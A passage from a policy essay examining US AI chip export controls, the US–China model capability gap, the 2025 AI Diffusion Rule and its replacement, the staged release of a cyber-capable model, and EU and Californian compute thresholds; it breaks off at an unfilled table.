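The biggest relaxation began in December 2025, when President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X if the US government received a 25% fee. According to JD Supra, the January 2026 rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900, so the performance limit is just high enough to include both. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above it, at about 36,000. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of refusal generally still applies to stronger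 chips, including when the buyer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

In July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was partly responsible, because it had held back its own permission until August, when it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter. In November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops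 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

That same week, the Commerce Department turned to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule requires overseas data centres to check their customers' identity and ownership, and is meant to keep companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

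### How many months behind

The frontier would count as frozen if the gap between the best American and Chinese models stopped shrinking, if China's share of the world's AI compute stopped rising, and if no more Chinese companies came near the frontier. The gap is the easiest of these to measure. Analysts usually express it as how many months ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now.

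To compare models that took different tests, analysts borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses its simplest form:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties to the results at once adjusts for some models having taken harder tests than others. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated, scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that the DeepSeek model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

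Epoch AI, a research group, applies a similar method to a wider set of tests in its Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has varied between four months and 14. That series ends in December 2025. Later estimates come from CAISI, from UK AISI, which is the British government's AI Security Institute, and from the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

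| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Provisional score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

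The two results for Kimi K3, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot, show how much the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, at which K3 is very good. Epoch's index also includes research-level mathematics, where K3 scored below an American model seven months older. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro also vary with the tests. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a published mathematics competition it scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for a published test, on purpose or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests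 before seeing the results, and the British estimate is fairly close to its own.

Other headline figures are harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top models at 2.7%. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Six months later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

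On the better measures, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed from about eight months to about five between April and July 2026. Some of that narrowing reflects release timing, since the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows when an American one does. By November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Estimates since 2023 show the gap moving up and down without clearly closing or widening.

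The same lag in months also leaves a larger capability gap when models improve quickly. Scaling01 reports that the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country four months behind has models that can complete tasks half as long as the frontier models can, and a country eight months behind has models that can complete tasks a quarter as long. Scaling01 also distinguishes the time since American models were at China's current level from the time China will need to reach today's American level, and the second is longer. Scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its April 2026 launch.

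### Compute and Huawei's chips

Estimates of compute are much rougher, because companies keep their numbers private and Chinese companies disclose the least. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public records of about 500 large AI computing clusters. By their count, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in early 2025, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. Their records covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true shares could be quite different. An unknown number of restricted chips has also reached China despite the controls.

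China's future share depends heavily on Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Both figures are small compared with Nvidia's output of several million, and each Ascend is weaker than Nvidia's newest chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's entire 2025 output had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that proportion to fall as Nvidia improved.

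The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that they are short of chips. To save resources for existing customers, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers days after launching Kimi K3, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. Domestic chips do not yet make up the shortfall. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said in a story carried by Egypt Independent, because American restrictions also keep Chinese chipmakers from expanding production.

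If the controls froze anything, it was probably China's position behind the United States in compute. Nobody can show that China's share fell, because there is no reliable figure for it before October 2022. But with 15% of the counted capacity and a small fraction of Nvidia's chip output, China has little prospect of overtaking the United States in compute soon.

### The companies near the frontier

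The number of Chinese companies developing models, however, has grown. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but names 15 Chinese companies with their own model families. Some entered late from other industries. Xiaomi, a maker of phones and household goods, launched its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, reached the top three there in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Low prices help a model on OpenRouter, so popularity there does not prove that a model is at the frontier. But when CAISI examined an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

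The Stanford index counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and few from anywhere else. In Epoch's data for the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 147, DeepSeek's R1 scored 142, and Mistral Medium 3, from France's leading AI company, scored 135. No company from India, Brazil or any African country was close.

### Failure, delay or stimulus

Many observers took the release of Kimi K3 as proof that the controls had failed, but the broader tests do not support so strong a conclusion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding and cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship. In a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the conventional belief in a lag of six to eight months had been overturned,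 according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But when British and American government testers gave K3 a simulated corporate network to attack, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A more persuasive reading is that the controls did deprive China of compute but efficient engineering hid the loss. Epoch's estimates of training compute fit this well. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a fifth of that and scored 19 points higher on Epoch's index. The American company xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 120 times as much as Moonshot used, though this estimate is very uncertain. Grok 4 scored only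 two points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's efficiency shows that engineering could replace some compute, but not that Moonshot was better off with less of it, because American developers also make their training more efficient.

A shortage of compute does more damage after a company has trained its model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make that product in large numbers or try out many new designs. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that the chip shortage slows each round of experiments and that the American advantage in coding agents is not shrinking. Fedasiuk told The Washington Post that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be about "deploying frontier capability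 not building it". On that view, the number of months separating Chinese and American models is the wrong measure, because a control can leave a country's best model nearly level with its rivals' but keep most of its people and companies from using it.

Supporters of the controls conclude that Washington should tighten them. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, warns that they will catch up if the United States leaves loopholes open. Its post sets out two scenarios for 2028, and in the one Anthropic prefers, democracies "set the rules and norms around AI". That phrase does not specify whether large developing democracies such as India and Brazil would help write those rules or only follow them.

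Other critics say the controls will backfire by speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers now have good reason to build a self-sufficient chip supply chain. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 is consistent with this, since keeping Nvidia chips out left more of the market to Huawei. James reports that domestic chips were already taking over the market by the time the first deliveries came. The best evidence is LongCat 2.0, which Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips.

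India built its PARAM supercomputer after a similar refusal, but its engineers could buy foreign processors. Chinese engineers must make their own, and the controls on chipmaking machines hinder the domestic production that the chip controls encourage. Beijing had wanted chip independence well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 gave it another reason to hurry. The 2022 controls probably sped up an existing programme by giving it customers who could not buy elsewhere.

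### What would have happened anyway

Epoch's series begins in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it has no earlier data on the gap for comparison. The controls also took effect slowly, because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first rule, and a company can go on using chips for years after it loses the right to buy more. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, so V3 is weak evidence about what China can do under the stricter limits that followed.

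Even without export controls, China might have had fewer chips than the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese companies' chip shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas the Stanford index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. An estimate of the controls' effect would have to exclude the chips that Chinese companies could not have afforded and those that Beijing turned away.

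No country is similar enough to China to make a good comparison. European companies have been free to buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet the leading one is further behind the frontier than DeepSeek on Epoch's scores. This is evidence against the idea that compute controls alone decide who stays near the frontier. It is weak evidence about the controls' effect on China, which has more AI developers than Europe and might have done even better with the same access to chips.

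Some of Chinese developers' progress also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale attempts at this to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it contributed. A developer that learns partly by copying would tend to stay a few months behind with or without a chip shortage, so a steady lag doesn't show whether the controls worked. The lag is also hard to measure because American companies may use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and a company that delays its best models for safety reasons makes its rivals look closer than they are.

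The second reading, a real loss of compute offset by efficiency and imitation, fits the evidence best. The United States has stayed first throughout, but China has kept pace and more of its companies have started competing, so the controls did not freeze the frontier. The data cannot show whether China would have overtaken the United States without them. China's record should not reassure other latecomers much, because China already had a dozen or more capable developers, a chip industry and a huge home market. The same restrictions would probably hold back a country without these advantages far more.

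### Open-weight models as a route for latecomers

Such a country can still download open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and the strongest are now Chinese. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A ministry or start-up can adapt such a model to local languages and run it on its own machines, where no foreign company can switch it off.

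The American controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a China that is short of advanced chips and has organised its AI around open development and rapid use. A company that cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres loses less by letting others run its models. As a challenger, it also has a commercial motive to give its product away to win users from the market leader, so the controls are at most part of the explanation.

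A country can download an open-weight model for free, but it has to pay to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running K3 takes about 20 of them, or half that if engineers store the parameters less precisely. Many governments could afford 20 chips, but few could afford the thousands needed to serve a whole population. The chips are mostly American, and the United States controls their sale to a growing list of countries besides China. Open weights therefore spare a late-developing country the cost of training a model, but chip controls can still limit how widely it uses one.

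Whether a latecomer has also become dependent on China depends on what Chinese companies do next. Alibaba released the weights of a mid-sized Qwen3 model in 2025 but withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max, and sold access to it instead. Epoch's records also list some Kimi models under licences that restrict their use. If Chinese companies closed their best models, latecomers would keep the old ones, but these would quickly fall behind. The length of the tasks that frontier models can manage is doubling every four months, so a model that was level with the frontier would, a year later, manage tasks only an eighth as long as the newest models could.

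Renting from American companies carries its own risk. Kumar and Sahu's *Where Are They Now* describes a 2026 US directive to suspend foreigners' access to the most powerful American model overnight. A country that builds on open-weight models instead can choose among those from Mistral, OpenAI and several Chinese companies that compete hard. It is less dependent than a customer with one supplier, although most of its good options are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict all the Chinese ones at once.

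Open weights are only a partial ladder in List's sense. Local engineers who adapt a model learn skills they would not learn by renting one, and they can study how its makers built it. They do not learn to train a frontier model from scratch, which still takes more compute than any companies outside the US and China have shown they can assemble. Open weights also weaken the safety argument for the controls. The controls have not stopped anyone from obtaining models a few months behind the frontier, and developers can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves, as CAISI points out in its report on GLM-5.2.

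## The 2025 US plan to ration AI chips by country

Until January 2025, American chip controls applied mainly to China and a limited list of other countries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required an American licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and capped how many most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The rule is a detailed record of how American officials meant to divide up the world's computing power, but it is not evidence of how much rationing holds latecomers back, because nobody had to obey it.

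### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorts countries into three groups. The top group is the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies from these countries could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used two criteria to choose partners. A partner's government had to have measures against chips leaking to adversaries. The bureau also applied a political test, which was whether the partner's companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

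The bottom group was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, where officials would keep refusing nearly all licences. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it included China and Russia, but also Haiti, Somalia, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

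The groups reflect countries' ties to the United States better than their wealth. No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia made the top group. South Korea and Taiwan did, although both industrialised late, but Switzerland and 17 members of the European Union did not.

### What the middle group could buy

The bureau counted chips by processing performance, the score it also uses in the China controls. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, scores about 15,830. Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million on the combined score of its chips for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. They could double the cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

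Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could import chips with a total score of up to 26.9 million a year, and these did not count towards the national cap, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Data-centre operators that passed a security review had a separate allowance for each country they worked in, rising from 633 million in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027.

A company from a country in the top group could apply for a single approval that covered data centres in most of the world. An approved company had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in top-group countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described the approved operators as mainly the big American cloud companies.

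To see what these limits mean, divide the national cap by the H100's score: 790 million ÷ 15,830 is about 49,900 chips. The length of a training run is then

time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. With every chip under the cap working on it, the run would last 10²⁶ ÷ (49,900 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4), or about 5.1 million seconds, which is 59 days. The same sum for the other limits gives:

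| Limit for the middle group | H100s | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National cap, to the end of 2027 | 49,900 | 59 days |
| National cap, doubled | 99,800 | 29 days |
| Approved operator, early 2025 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Approved operator, 2027 | 319,900 | 9 days |

The cap was therefore not tiny, but Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about five times as much compute, and a run of that size would have occupied a country's entire allowance for almost ten months. Few countries could have put all their chips into one project, because banks, universities and cloud companies would have wanted them too. The small-order exemption alone would have let one buyer import almost enough chips in a single year to repeat DeepSeek's V3 run, since the H800s used for it have nearly the same processing performance as H100s.

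There is no firm total for the chips that India or Brazil had at the time. In January 2025 India's government said companies had offered about 14,400 H100s and H200s to its subsidised national pool, less than a third of the cap. Brazil's fastest supercomputer, which belonged to the oil company Petrobras, had about 2,000 older A100s. Their combined score equals that of about 640 H100s, or just over 1% of the cap. The bureau planned to count only chips exported after the rule took effect. India might have reached the cap by 2027 if its plans had gone well, and Brazil probably would not have come near it without many new foreign data centres.

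Every middle-group country had the same cap regardless of size, which worked out to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. The cap was also fixed until the end of 2027, while the allowance for approved operators grew eightfold. TrendForce reports a warning from CSIS that the caps might in effect shrink as hardware improved. A score of 790 million covers about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, far fewer than in the clusters that leading companies were planning.

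### One generation behind

The part of the rule most useful to critics is the allowance for approved operators, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set to match clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those that the most advanced models would need. A company in Bangalore or São Paulo could have met every security condition and still been deliberately kept about a year behind. It could not easily have rented the missing computing power either, because top-group companies that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to rent outsiders enough to train the largest closed models unless the bureau agreed.

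The bureau also controlled the models themselves. Anyone sending the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) abroad would have needed a licence if the model was trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Officials would normally have refused the licence if the recipient was based outside the top group. The control also covered foreign models if their developers had used chips made with American technology. An Indian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed the US government's permission to copy it to its own data centre in Kenya.

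Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model no more capable than the best open one, so the limit would have risen as open models improved. The bureau also let people in the middle group use the most advanced American models over the internet. Its case for fairness depended heavily on this access, since a country that could rent the best models would lose less by being unable to train or store them.

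Officials said advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. They also said that Chinese companies had already bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and that model weights could be spread everywhere after a single theft. Releasing the technology in stages, they argued, would give researchers time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the next group of countries got it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also treats the leakage of chips to China through third countries as a central concern.

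These reasons justify guarding the chips and weights more easily than they justify a one-year lag for operators that had already passed a security review. Some of the lag was a safety margin, because thefts can happen even at a trusted operator. But the bureau also cited the 2018 export-control law, which treats keeping America's technological lead as a national security interest, so the security motive can't be cleanly separated from the competitive one.

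### Why Washington withdrew it

On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department promised a replacement, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department called the requirements "burdensome", according to the research firm Kharon. It also said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the same complaint that the middle group had made.

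Much of the pressure was commercial. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes lobbying by chipmakers and by companies with data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from American partners and allies. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The late-developing countries in the middle group benefited from the withdrawal, but the best-documented opposition came from richer allies and American companies that wanted to sell abroad.

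### Deals, Pax Silica and the new licences

The Trump administration first replaced quotas with bargaining. In the same week that it dropped the rule, it announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 it allowed one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even if each chip is given only the score of the slightly older B200, that is about one and a half times what the rule would have allowed a whole country before any doubling. The Gulf states had money to invest in America and cheap energy for data centres, which most countries in the middle group could not match.

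A broader offer came in December 2025 with Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that by June the group had 24 members and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the effort, presented AI as a source of growth to share with partners and said he saw "no ceiling to technology". In November India signed a further declaration with the United States and eight other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

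Pax Silica gives latecomers a way to take part in the industry, though possibly in one of its less profitable roles. *Int’l groups show solidarity to Filipinos vs Pax Silica* (Rosete, 2026) covers protesters who object that mining for the group's supply chains deprives indigenous peoples of their land. Membership also does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, but within a year the United States had put it on a list of countries that need special permission to buy them.

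That list is part of the November 2026 rule, which also restricts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It set no national quotas, but it restored older licence requirements for some countries and added new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the ground that chips might leak from there to China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping customers from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries.

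Brazil is the only Latin American country among the five (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes Washington for never explaining the choice, and suggests that the cause may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the measure is not an embargo. It lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, and it could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government wants to buy.

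An exemption from the new requirement matters more to the ladder-pulling charge than the licences do. Morrison Foerster explains that sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters or American parents need only a report, not a licence. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can. US officials can defend this on security grounds, since they can inspect and punish an American company more readily, but the exemption still favours foreign ownership of Brazil's computing power.

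### Rationing models: the Mythos release

In 2026 a company and a government also rationed access to finished models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public because the model was skilled at finding security flaws in software. The US government received access, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic also gave access to a group of companies and other organisations that it called Project Glasswing. The named launch partners were American, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also took part. In June Anthropic released a version with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to everyone in the countries it served.

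The case for releasing such a model in stages is strong. A tool that finds unknown flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so defenders need time to fix them before attackers get the tool. The companies that make the most widely used software are sensible first recipients, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lagos gets the same fix as one in London. Most of those companies happen to be American. The public had to wait only about two months.

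But the benefit does not reach everyone. Many countries run tax, payment or health systems that local programmers built, and no American company will repair those. A government outside the early group could not check its own systems with Mythos while others were doing so. Anthropic, a private company, chose who got the model, so latecomers had no say. It could have met much of this complaint by publishing criteria and letting any country's cyber-defence team apply, at little extra risk if it vetted the teams properly.

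Within days of the public release, the US government ordered an end to foreigners' access, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers still had the preview version, including Cisco and the American security company Dragos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost its access. It is hard to justify cutting off a public cyber-defence agency on the grounds that defenders need a head start.

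Stanciuc (2026) predicted in *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* that the precedent would outlast the order. The precedent undercut what officials had said in 2025, when they defended limits on chips and weights partly on the grounds that everyone could still use the best models over the internet. Their successors stopped people from doing that 17 months later.

Developing-country governments seem to have said little in public about Mythos itself. The closest complaint is about ordinary access. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was also in the Diffusion Rule's bottom group, had to disguise their location to use Claude. Mbaya writes that they had the devices and the skills and lacked only "approval from whoever owns the platform". In September 2026, after approaching Anthropic,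 the country's digital ministry announced that Claude was available. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed.

### Permission instead of a ban

A fixed ban is harsh, but a government can plan around it. India knew it could not buy the Cray supercomputer it wanted, so it built its own, PARAM. Under the Diffusion Rule, each middle-group country would at least have known what it could expect to buy until the end of 2027. Under the policy that followed, access depends more on US permission, which the United States can give generously, as it did in the Gulf, or withhold without explanation, as it did with Brazil.

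Most of the middle group can buy more chips than the plan would have allowed. India is not on the November 2026 list and has no cap, and even the five new countries may get licences for more than 49,900 chips. Events since 2025 therefore give little support to the charge that American rules have frozen the ranking of countries. The one-generation lag shows that officials were prepared to keep foreign operators behind, but the plan lapsed before anyone could measure its effect. The plan is also weak evidence of hostility to late developers in particular, since it put Switzerland below South Korea.

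The complaint about voice is better supported. Officials issued both the Diffusion Rule and its successor before asking for comments. Foreign objections helped defeat the first rule, so middle-group countries had some influence, but mostly when their interests matched those of American companies.

The case best supports the charge of lasting dependence. The US government controls most of the supply of advanced chips, and in June 2026 it showed it would cut off foreign users of a leading model without notice. The exemption in the November rule then made it easier for Brazil to host American-owned computing power than to acquire its own. A country in that position has to stay on good terms with Washington to be sure of keeping its access to AI.

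## Compute thresholds in European and Californian law, set against models from developing countries

Laws in the European Union and California let a developer train a model of any size but impose obligations on the developer once the model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP. For a company in Bangalore or Riyadh, this is much milder than an American refusal to sell it chips. It could still amount to ladder-pulling if companies in late-developing countries were near the thresholds and could not afford to comply.

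### What the two laws require

| Training compute | Law | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | All of the above, plus notification, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
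| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | A short public report on each model, and incident reports |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue above $500 million | California's SB 53 | The report and incident reports, plus a published safety framework and regular risk assessments |

The European Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold and presumes that a model above it has "systemic risk", because its capabilities probably match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than that, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is that capable. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument, the extra duties end only when it notifies the developer.

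The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will usually treat a model above this figure as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not count, however large it is. The Commission first proposed 10²² but raised the figure because its examples of models below 10²³ were research projects by academics and non-profits, which it did not think typical of what the Act should cover.

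The Act applies to anyone, wherever they are based, who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering it for download. Developers of open-source models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can skip most of the paperwork but still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

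The EU amended the AI Act a few weeks earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main change gives companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still covers developers outside the EU.

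California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its 10²⁶ threshold includes any fine-tuning the developer does after the original training run. The bill's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which the bill pursues mainly through a revenue test. A developer above 10²⁶ with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about its model, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers responded to opposition by raising the revenue test from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

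### The charge in "The LLM Mirage"

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that safety through scarcity means "enforced technological underdevelopment" for countries in the Global South. They write that when compute is the main trigger for oversight, it becomes "a barrier to entry for local innovation" and pushes countries into renting AI from the Global North. They also argue that compliance costs burden small laboratories more than large companies.

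These critics also object that compute thresholds ignore the AI that already harms people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Much of it is imported surveillance software not built on large language models. This is a fair criticism of any regime that regulates only by compute, though the EU AI Act also regulates particular uses, whatever the model's size.

The claim that compute thresholds act as a barrier has less support. Gupta and Reddie write mainly about American security policy, and their clearest example is the Diffusion Rule, which rationed chips. They do not name any developer in the Global South that a reporting threshold has held back.

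### Where real models fall

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, has published the numbers needed to check. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. Both are mixtures of experts. The smaller has 2.4 billion active parameters and the larger has 10.3 billion, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. The larger model's training compute is therefore

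6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The table gives the same calculation for models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the national programme AI Singapore and the South African company Lelapa AI. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Metabrain, which the Saudi oil company Aramco built.

| Model | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute | Against 10²³ | Against 10²⁵ | Against 10²⁶ |
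|---|---|---|---|---|---|
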